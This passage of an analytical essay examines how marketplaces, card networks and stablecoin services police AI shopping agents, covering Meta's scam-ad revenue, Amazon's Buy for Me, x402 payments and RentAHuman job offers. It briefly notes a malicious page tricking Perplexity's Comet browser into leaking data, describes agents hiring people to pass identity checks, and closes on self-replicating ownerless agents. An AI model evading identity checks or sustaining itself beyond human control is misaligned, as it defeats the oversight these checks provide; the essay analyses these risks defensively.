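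When suspected fraudsters fell below the 95% threshold, Meta charged them more to win its advertising auctions. These "penalty bids" made scams less profitable, but Meta earned more from each scam advertisement that still ran. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that scam reports fell during testing and advertising revenue fell slightly.

The documents reported by Reuters also compare costs much as the test does. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. Every six months, it earned $3.5 billion from just the scam advertisements that presented "higher legal risk", so less than eight weeks of that revenue would cover the fines. In the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

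Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have stopped more of the fraud than it did. In 2024 about 19% of its revenue from these advertisers came from scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A special team cut that to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then paused the team's work and disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. When staff asked whether Meta would penalise high-spending Chinese partners that ran scams, the answer was reportedly "No", because of "high revenue impact" (Fortune, 2025). Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

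Meta says the documents give a selective view and the 10% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate advertisements, but it declined to give a corrected figure. It also says it removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025 and cut user reports of them by 58% over 18 months. A lower estimate would weaken the claim about scale, but it would not explain why the company set a limit, firm or not, on how much its enforcement team could cost it.

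### What Amazon loses when software does the shopping

Amazon's advertising revenue gives it a financial reason to bar agents that do no harm. That revenue passed $70 billion in the year to March 2026 (Amazon, 2026) and reached $78.0 billion in the year to September (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*). In the third quarter, advertising brought in $19.64 billion, which was 9.7% of Amazon's total sales and about an eighth of its sales outside cloud computing. Some of the advertising revenue comes from Prime Video and other websites, but Amazon doesn't publish how much.

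A person shopping for headphones on Amazon sees sponsored listings, but an agent may load the same listings without anyone seeing them. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* concludes that Amazon is fighting agents partly to keep control of the advertisements that shoppers see. In an analysis of the Perplexity case, EMARKETER also points out that Amazon could lose information about what customers looked at before they bought, which helps it sell advertising.

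Amazon says in its complaint against Perplexity, quoted by PPC Land, that advertisers pay to reach humans, so its engineers must detect agents' visits and exclude them before billing advertisers. That work costs money, but if every agent carried a label, Amazon could exclude the visits with a simple filter. Labels would not recover the ad income Amazon loses when an agent visits in place of a human. Only a ban on agents, or an agent of Amazon's own, would protect that income.

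Amazon would currently lose little of its $78 billion in advertising income to agents. If they placed one in 6,150 of its orders, the share estimated for Black Friday, and advertising income fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $13 million. At the 10% share that Accenture Song's chief thinks possible next year, it would lose $7.8 billion. Amazon's current policy makes more sense as protection against future losses than as a response to today's agents.

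Amazon's other reasons for exclusion have some basis. Its complaint cites security researchers who found that a malicious page could trick Perplexity's Comet browser into revealing private data, so L is above zero. But Amazon's published terms for shoppers' agents mostly concern labels and access. An agent that identifies itself and spends $150 instead of $120 breaks none of those rules, and Amazon earns a higher commission from the seller. The test would predict this emphasis for a company that loses advertising income to agents but bears little of the cost when they overspend.

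Competition authorities have begun to look at similar conflicts outside marketplaces. In December 2025, Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off its messaging service, WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own chatbot. The European Commission opened an investigation the same month. No authority appears to have ruled on whether a marketplace may bar rival shopping agents.

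### Amazon's agent in other people's shops

Amazon also has an agent that buys from other shops. Amazon explains that when a customer searches for a branded product in its app, some results come from the brand's own website, and some of those have a "Buy for Me" button. If the customer taps it, an AI agent places the order on the brand's site with the payment and delivery details that Amazon already holds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026). The customer never leaves Amazon's app, so Amazon can still show them advertisements, an opportunity it loses when an outside agent does the shopping.

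Some merchants learned of the service only when orders came in. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, noticed purchases from jumbled email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". She wasn't worried at first, because she was gaining customers, but then people began to complain. According to The Decoder, Amanda Stewart, founder of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, found 4,000 of her products on Amazon and had received about 16 orders through the service. BusinessCloud reports that two sellers told the Financial Times about orders for goods that were out of stock, wrongly priced or mislabelled.

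A merchant named Chua surveyed brands that believed Amazon had listed their products without consent and received 145 responses, according to Modern Retail (2026). Because Chua invited only brands with a complaint, the survey can't show how common the problem was.

Amazon calls Buy for Me a test. It says that it checks prices and stock and that merchants can opt out by email, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon's “Buy for Me” Feature Draws Scrutiny From Independent Sellers*. Buy for Me roughly meets the standard that Amazon sets for visiting agents, because the email addresses name Amazon and merchants can opt out, whereas Perplexity stayed after Amazon had told it to leave.

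The two companies therefore acted differently, but Amazon still gave itself better terms than it gives others. Merchants could object to Buy for Me's listings only after discovering them, whereas Amazon forbids outside agents from entering its store if it doesn't want them there. Besides shopping, Buy for Me published listings with errors that merchants then had to explain to customers. Amazon benefited from the service while merchants bore much of the harm, so s was low for Amazon's own agent while R gave Amazon a reason to be strict with other companies' agents.

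### Networks and processors as judges of agents

Card networks and processors also have conflicts of interest, because they earn more as card payments grow and they run or plan to rely on the registers used to admit agents. But most of them have no shop to protect, so they would seem better placed than marketplaces to judge agents fairly.

Suppose a network earns 0.2% on $1 billion of agent purchases a year, roughly the annual rate that Stripe's agent payments reached over Black Friday weekend. The network earns $2 million. At the $218 average in Forter's data, $1 billion is about 4.6 million orders. If 1% of those orders exceed the customer's limit by $30 each, customers and merchants lose about $1.4 million, and the network loses almost nothing.

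The network could threaten to remove the agent unless its maker fixes the fault, but with s near zero it has little reason to do so, and even less if the agent is popular. Meta's documents show the same tendency with advertisers. A small advertiser could be blocked after eight flags for financial fraud, while some of the largest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Muse placed over half of the agent orders that Forter counted in late November, so removing it would lose a network more volume than removing any other agent.

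Card networks could also use their registers of agents to keep out competition, because they have a stake in how those agents pay. An agent that pays by bank transfer deprives Visa and Mastercard of their fees. If shops trust only agents on the networks' registers, the networks could make it hard for such an agent to buy from any shop. Neither company appears to have refused an agent for this reason, and both have helped to write standards that others can use.

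Payment processors are sometimes too quick to refuse business. For example, they pushed game shops to drop lawful titles that earned the processors little and might have brought them fines. American Express has better incentives with registered agents, because it has promised to cover their mistakes and so bears nearly all of the resulting losses.

### When honest enforcement pays

Platforms do a lot of enforcement without a regulator ordering them to. Fraud scoring is good at stopping payments with stolen cards largely because merchants and banks lose money when it fails. A platform's interests seriously conflict with good enforcement only where someone else bears the loss, and three pressures can shift that loss back towards the platform.

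The risk of losing customers gives a marketplace a reason to enforce. If it earns $150 a year from each customer, and a fifth of the customers harmed by an overspending agent leave for a year, it loses an average of $30 per harmed customer (0.2 × $150). If the agent also cost each of those customers $30, the marketplace's loss equals 100% of theirs, even without a law making it liable. Stone made a version of this argument for Meta when he said that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams on its platforms.

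Customers can leave a platform only if they notice the harm and have somewhere else to go. Someone who buys from sellers whose agents have colluded on prices sees nothing wrong, and a fan who wants to see a particular singer usually can't choose the ticket seller.

Competition also makes excluding agents expensive. Walmart and Etsy have direct relationships with ChatGPT, and EMARKETER expects the growth of agents to favour them. If customers start sending agents to Walmart because Amazon turns them away, Amazon's F rises. Chris Jones of PSE Consulting told PPC Land that almost all the merchants his firm speaks to are keen to work with agents. This is an impression, not a count, but it fits the test, because most merchants earn far less from advertising than Amazon does. Amazon may also be becoming more open to agents. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that the company expected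 to partner with outside agents over time, according to CX Dive. A partnership would let Amazon charge for access or set terms that protect its advertising, so its refusals may partly be a way to bargain.

Meta's documents contain the best evidence for the third pressure, liability. In October 2024 executives proposed concentrating enforcement on countries where they feared regulators would act soon, instead of cracking down everywhere. Stone disputes that Meta acts only under pressure. But if the documents are accurate, enforcement followed the threat of penalties quite closely. That would leave users in countries with weak regulators less protected, but it would also mean that well-designed penalties could improve enforcement.

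### Remedies that change the platform's sums

Each of the main proposals changes a different part of the test.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Raises s | The platform bans the harmful agent once it bears more than 17% of the harm |
| Neutral access rules | Stop R from counting | The platform admits the harmless agent (0 < 5) |
| Published enforcement data | Raises s if customers or regulators respond, and helps them estimate L and W | Depends on who reads the data and can act on it |
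| Independent registers | Give the decision to someone without F or R | Both answers improve, if the register can find the facts and pay its costs |

Too much **liability** can easily make a platform ban too many agents. In this example, a platform that paid for all the harm would ban any agent that caused more than $17,000 a month, although a ban is worthwhile only above $32,000. The platform would consider its own lost fees but not what buyers and sellers lose from the ban. It would ban at the right threshold if it paid for 53% of the harm (17 ÷ 32), but no court could work out that percentage for every agent. A simpler rule would make platforms pay only for clear failures, such as processing an order above a spending limit they had received.

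The BOTS Act punishes people who get around a ticket seller's limits and those who knowingly resell the tickets, so a company that sets no limits has nothing for anyone to get around. In its answer to the FTC, Live Nation warns that if the law also makes platforms liable when brokers get around their limits, platforms may drop those limits or close their resale services. Live Nation has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point also applies to AI agents. A law that penalised marketplaces for failing to enforce their own agent policies would reward those with no policy. Liability should depend on the harm to the customer, whether or not the platform had a rule against the conduct that caused it.

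**Neutral access rules** would require a large marketplace to hold outside agents to the same conditions as its own, and to refuse one only for a reason connected with harm. Amazon could still exclude an agent for leaking passwords, but not for failing to view advertisements. Because a company can present almost any commercial motive as a security concern, someone outside the company would have to examine the evidence.

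Such a rule might also weaken some useful enforcement. The platform banned the harmful agent that threatened $8,000 of advertising income only because it took R into account. Without R, the platform would tolerate the agent again (10 < 17), so a neutral access rule works better alongside some liability. Another option is to let marketplaces charge agents for access. In the harmless agent example, a charge that brought in more than $3,000 a month would make the agent profitable to admit. But a dominant marketplace could set the charge high enough to amount to a ban, so a regulator would probably have to cap it.

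**Publishing data** would cost the least and could start soonest, but the figures companies now choose to publish are of limited use. Live Nation reports blocking 260 million bot attempts a day, which doesn't measure how many tickets brokers bought above the limit. User reports can fall because there is less fraud or because fewer people bother to report it. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages, which would discourage people from reporting again.

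For AI agents, the useful figures would be how many orders each large agent placed, what share customers disputed, what share the platform refused and what share of those refusals it later reversed. A marketplace should publish the same figures for its own agents. If Amazon had done this for Buy for Me, merchants could have compared that agent's error rate with those of the agents Amazon keeps out.

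**An independent register** would decide which agents to admit without earning anything from their purchases or from advertising. If agents' makers funded it, it would have a reason to keep its largest members, much as a network does, so a levy on all the platforms that use it would be safer. It would see no transactions itself, so platforms would need to share their records of disputes with it. It also could not force a platform to admit agents. Amazon could go on refusing every agent on the register unless an access rule obliged it to give a reason.

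## Agents that trade or pay outside the checked channels

An agent that Amazon turns away can try a shop that doesn't check, and a dishonest seller whose account Amazon closes can open another somewhere else. When barred activity moves to channels with weaker checks instead of stopping, this is called displacement. It is the main threat to the first premise, that harmful agents must pass through a platform.

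Enforcement usually still reduces harm when it pushes agents into other channels. Suppose a marketplace bars 100 dishonest sellers. If 80 of them move to a smaller site, where each cheats a tenth as many customers, and the rest stop selling, cheating falls by 92% (1 − 0.8 × 0.1). The remaining damage depends on what the alternative channel can reach, what it costs to use, and whether anyone can trace the agent afterwards.

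| Where the activity moves | Reach | Cost of moving | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop with weaker checks | Wide for buyers, often narrow for sellers | Almost nothing for a buyer, but a seller loses its sales record | Good if the agent still pays by card |
| A payment nobody can reverse | Narrow for goods, wider for data and online services | Low | Stablecoin payments are public, but the names behind them aren't |
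| A borrowed human identity | As wide as the account it opens | A few dollars to a few hundred | Leads to the wrong person |

A shopping agent can easily move to another shop, and doing so is usually harmless, as when an undeclared agent buys the right headphones from Walmart instead of Amazon. An agent that overspends still overspends at the next shop, but it also still uses the customer's card, so the issuer and the card network can refuse the payment. Checks by card networks and issuers therefore remain much more effective than a single shop's rules when agents switch shops.

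Payments that can't be reversed are more worrying, partly because someone other than the agent may be trying to avoid the checks. A sham shop can ask for such a payment, as the ScamWorld site did when it requested its deposit through Zelle. The shop would need an acquirer to take cards, and the acquirer has a reason to check the shop, whereas accepting stablecoins requires only an address.

### Buying something for a cent

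A stablecoin is a crypto token whose issuer ties its value to a currency, usually the dollar. The owner keeps it in a wallet, software that holds the secret key needed to spend it. The x402 protocol lets an agent request something and pay for it from such a wallet in the same exchange of messages. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed x402 and handed it to a foundation that launched in April 2026 with forty member organisations.

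Suppose a shopping agent wants the price history of a pair of headphones, and a data service sells it for one cent. Following Coinbase's *How it works*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent requests the price history.
2. The service answers that it requires payment, using a long-dormant web status code, 402. It gives the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment of one cent, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
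4. The service asks a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain for it, to verify the payment.
5. The service prepares the price history and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, and pays the network's fee.
6. The service sends the price history and confirms the payment.

The signature covers the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator can't change either. According to Cloudflare, the facilitator never holds the money, and the buyer needs no account with the seller. Settlement takes about a second. Coinbase charges the seller a tenth of a cent per payment after the first thousand each month. This makes one-cent sales possible, since a fixed card fee would far exceed the price.

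Once an ordinary x402 payment settles, nobody can reverse it, though the seller can choose to refund it. Coinbase says that this protects sellers and leaves buyers responsible for choosing whom to pay. Instead of chargebacks, Coinbase's software lets buyers set limits beforehand by capping each payment and the total over a period, and by restricting the agent to approved recipients. A $120 cap would block a larger payment, but it wouldn't help a customer whose agent pays a sham shop $118.

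### How many of the payments are real

Estimates of x402 activity differ enormously because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Adjusted x402 volume since May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, one of the main blockchains, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | x402 on three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
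| Bitquery | Every payment that uses the same signing method on five blockchains, August 2026 alone | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

The last figure is the most misleading. About 88% of the money went through one contract that moves tokens between blockchains and is unrelated to agents, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses the most cautious total.

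Even the smaller totals include a lot of activity that isn't trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the recipients sent it. It found that 21% of payments on Base were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money went round in a loop. Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in late 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 64% of payments were between wallets that appeared to be linked. In one such group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the 337 wallets.

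Ling and colleagues don't call all of this activity fake, because some of the linked wallets may belong to a company that manages wallets for real customers. They conclude that independent trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money that demonstrably reached a service they could name. Inflating the number of payments is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each.

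The share of genuine trade that comes from AI agents is even harder to measure, because an ordinary script leaves the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the compliance company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, depending on how strict the test was. The tests treat a wallet that always pays the same price as a script, so they may miss agents that use only one service. Even the higher share comes to about $1.9 million over sixteen months, less than a tenth of what agents spent through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026.

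There isn't much to buy, either. Coinbase's catalogue had more than 25,000 listings on Base in June, but Ling and colleagues found that these led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10. In Bitquery's data, which also includes payments outside x402, the median seller on Base took $2.50 in August. A dishonest seller's agent barred from Amazon would find few victims here, and a shopping agent would struggle to find headphones. The first premise therefore still holds well for consumer goods. It is already weaker for data and online services, and would weaken for goods too if many shops began accepting stablecoins directly.

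### Who can stop a stablecoin payment

The payment has no issuing bank or acquirer, but several companies can still interfere with it.

The most powerful is the company that issues the token. USDC, issued by Circle, made up 99.6% of the value in Hodge's data, a higher concentration than the spam shops had with their three banks. In April, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN (2026), proposed requiring stablecoin issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions, and to obey lawful orders to do so. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), this duty would cover tokens held by people who were never the issuer's customers, but the issuer would have to identify only the customers it deals with directly. Circle might therefore have to freeze the wallet of someone it has never identified.

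Freezing a wallet works best against a known thief with a large balance. Someone must first link the wallet to a crime, and the freeze doesn't by itself return money to the victim. An issuer also can't see that a customer asked an agent for headphones under $120, so it has no more reason than a card issuer to suspect an agent that overspends.

Exchanges that turn stablecoins into dollars provide another check, because they generally have to identify their customers. A fraudster who needs dollars for rent has to go through that check, but an agent that spends its stablecoins directly on data or computing may never need to.

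Companies that provide wallets for agents can do more to stop a payment before it is sent. Coinbase keeps the secret keys to its agent wallets on its own systems, enforces spending limits and screens transfers against sanctions lists. But the user signs in with an emailed code, which shows much less about a person than a bank's identity check. Circle also uses emailed codes for its agent wallets, and warns that an agent with access to its owner's inbox can sign in without the owner. An agent can avoid both companies by generating its own key with free software.

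Facilitators could refuse payments too. Coinbase's facilitator checks the payer and the recipient for sanctions and other signs of risk, and it doesn't settle payments that fail the check. A single facilitator handled 64% of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base, which resembles the banking bottleneck in the spam trade. Spam shops needed days or weeks to replace a bank, however, whereas anyone may run an x402 facilitator and a seller can do without one.

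Investigators can use the public record after the fact to follow the tokens from wallet to wallet, as anyone can, but it doesn't identify the wallets' owners. Hodge notes that public registries let people claim an agent's address, but the claims are voluntary and unverified, and most participants haven't made one. The payments are also too small to trigger a review under nearly any value threshold, though there are enough of them to exceed nearly any limit on their number. Reviewing each payment would cost more than the payment is worth, so any monitoring has to track wallets over time.

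### Hiring a person to pass the check

An agent that can't pass an identity check may be able to pay someone who can. RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks and holds the payment until the work is done. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 job offers publicly visible on the site on 20 February.

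At least 99 of the 303 offers, or 32.7%, came through channels meant for software. The true share of automated posts could be higher, because a program can also use the ordinary website. However, a person can post through a software channel, so the figure isn't a count of AI employers. Some accounts do look automated, including one that posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart. Workers had little way of knowing whether a program had posted an offer, since the platform labelled the poster as human on all but three.

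Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive offers into six classes:

| Class | Offers | What the poster wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Photographs of places, or calls to organisations to check facts |
| Account fraud | 8 | New accounts opened in bulk, including verified financial accounts |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Paid follows and comments |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Registrations at crypto exchanges, with identity checks completed |
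| Identity proxy | 4 | Someone to appear as another person at work or in interviews |
| Help with login codes | 1 | Assistance with one-time passwords |

The classes are broad enough that calling a public library to confirm its opening hours counts as reconnaissance, though it may be harmless. The account and referral offers matter most here because the posters sought what an agent without a legal identity lacks. One poster offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform, and several offered $3 to $5 in crypto for a registration that included an identity check.

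These were offers, not completed frauds. At most about 2.4% of the 12,049 places advertised had been filled, and some posters may never have meant to pay. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a job, sent proof of having done it and heard nothing back. But the request for help with login codes drew 79 applications, so willing workers aren't scarce.

A marketplace that finds a borrowed identity can close the account and pursue the person named on it, but this does little to deter whoever controls the agent. The named person may have earned $150 and known nothing of the plan. Holding back the seller's money works better. A dishonest seller who spends $150 on an account expecting to collect $2,000 before anyone complains will make no profit if the marketplace still holds the $2,000 when the complaints arrive.

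### Seven rules for a small marketplace

RentAHuman could have caught much of this with simple screening rules. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven, which look for signs such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, contact outside the platform, or many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 offers, or 17.2% of the total. They judged 51 of these to be abusive and one (1.9%) to be wrongly flagged.

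That error rate is probably too low, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the offers and then tested them on the same offers. The numbers are also inconsistent, because the six classes contain only 35 offers in total, while the rules supposedly caught 51 abusive ones. If 35 is right, at least 17 of the 52 flags, or about a third, were mistaken.

The rules would be worth using even then. At $1 a review, checking all 52 flagged offers by hand would cost $52, and a moderator could do it in an afternoon. The rules would need regular updates, because posters would learn to reword their offers and split large ones into small ones. The cost of screening can't explain why the platform showed no sign of moderation when the researchers looked, or why offers that openly asked for accounts in bulk stayed up. A small site can be a poor enforcer simply because it hasn't tried, so pressure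 on the weakest sites could reduce displacement at little expense.

### An agent with nobody behind it

The ownerless agent is the hardest of the five test cases for platforms because it has no card to block and no principal to warn. It would need someone else's identity to open a regular account, but it can create a crypto wallet for free, receive stablecoins and buy from any service that accepts them.

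Whether an agent could keep this up alone depends on its ability to pass identity checks and earn money. *RepliBench*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, tested five models on tasks that an agent would need to do to copy and sustain itself. The models could do many of them, including renting computing power, but struggled with identity checks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that success on simplified tasks of this kind had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. Today's models are a year newer, so identity checks are probably a weaker barrier than either publication suggests.

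In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what capable agents would need to support themselves on a large scale and found no decisive barrier. The analysis was about future agents and did not show that any existing model could do this.

More recent evidence suggests that earning money is a serious obstacle even when identity checks aren't. All fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' real-money trial lost money, although they had bank accounts from the start. The trial lasted only 77 hours, a short time for any new business, but an agent that must pay for its own computing might not have much longer.

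An agent that starts with stolen or donated money doesn't have to earn any. If it held that money in USDC, Circle, which issues the currency, could freeze it if someone traced the wallet. The company renting the agent computers could also switch them off. Neither company is a shop or a bank, and both could act without knowing who the agent's principal was.
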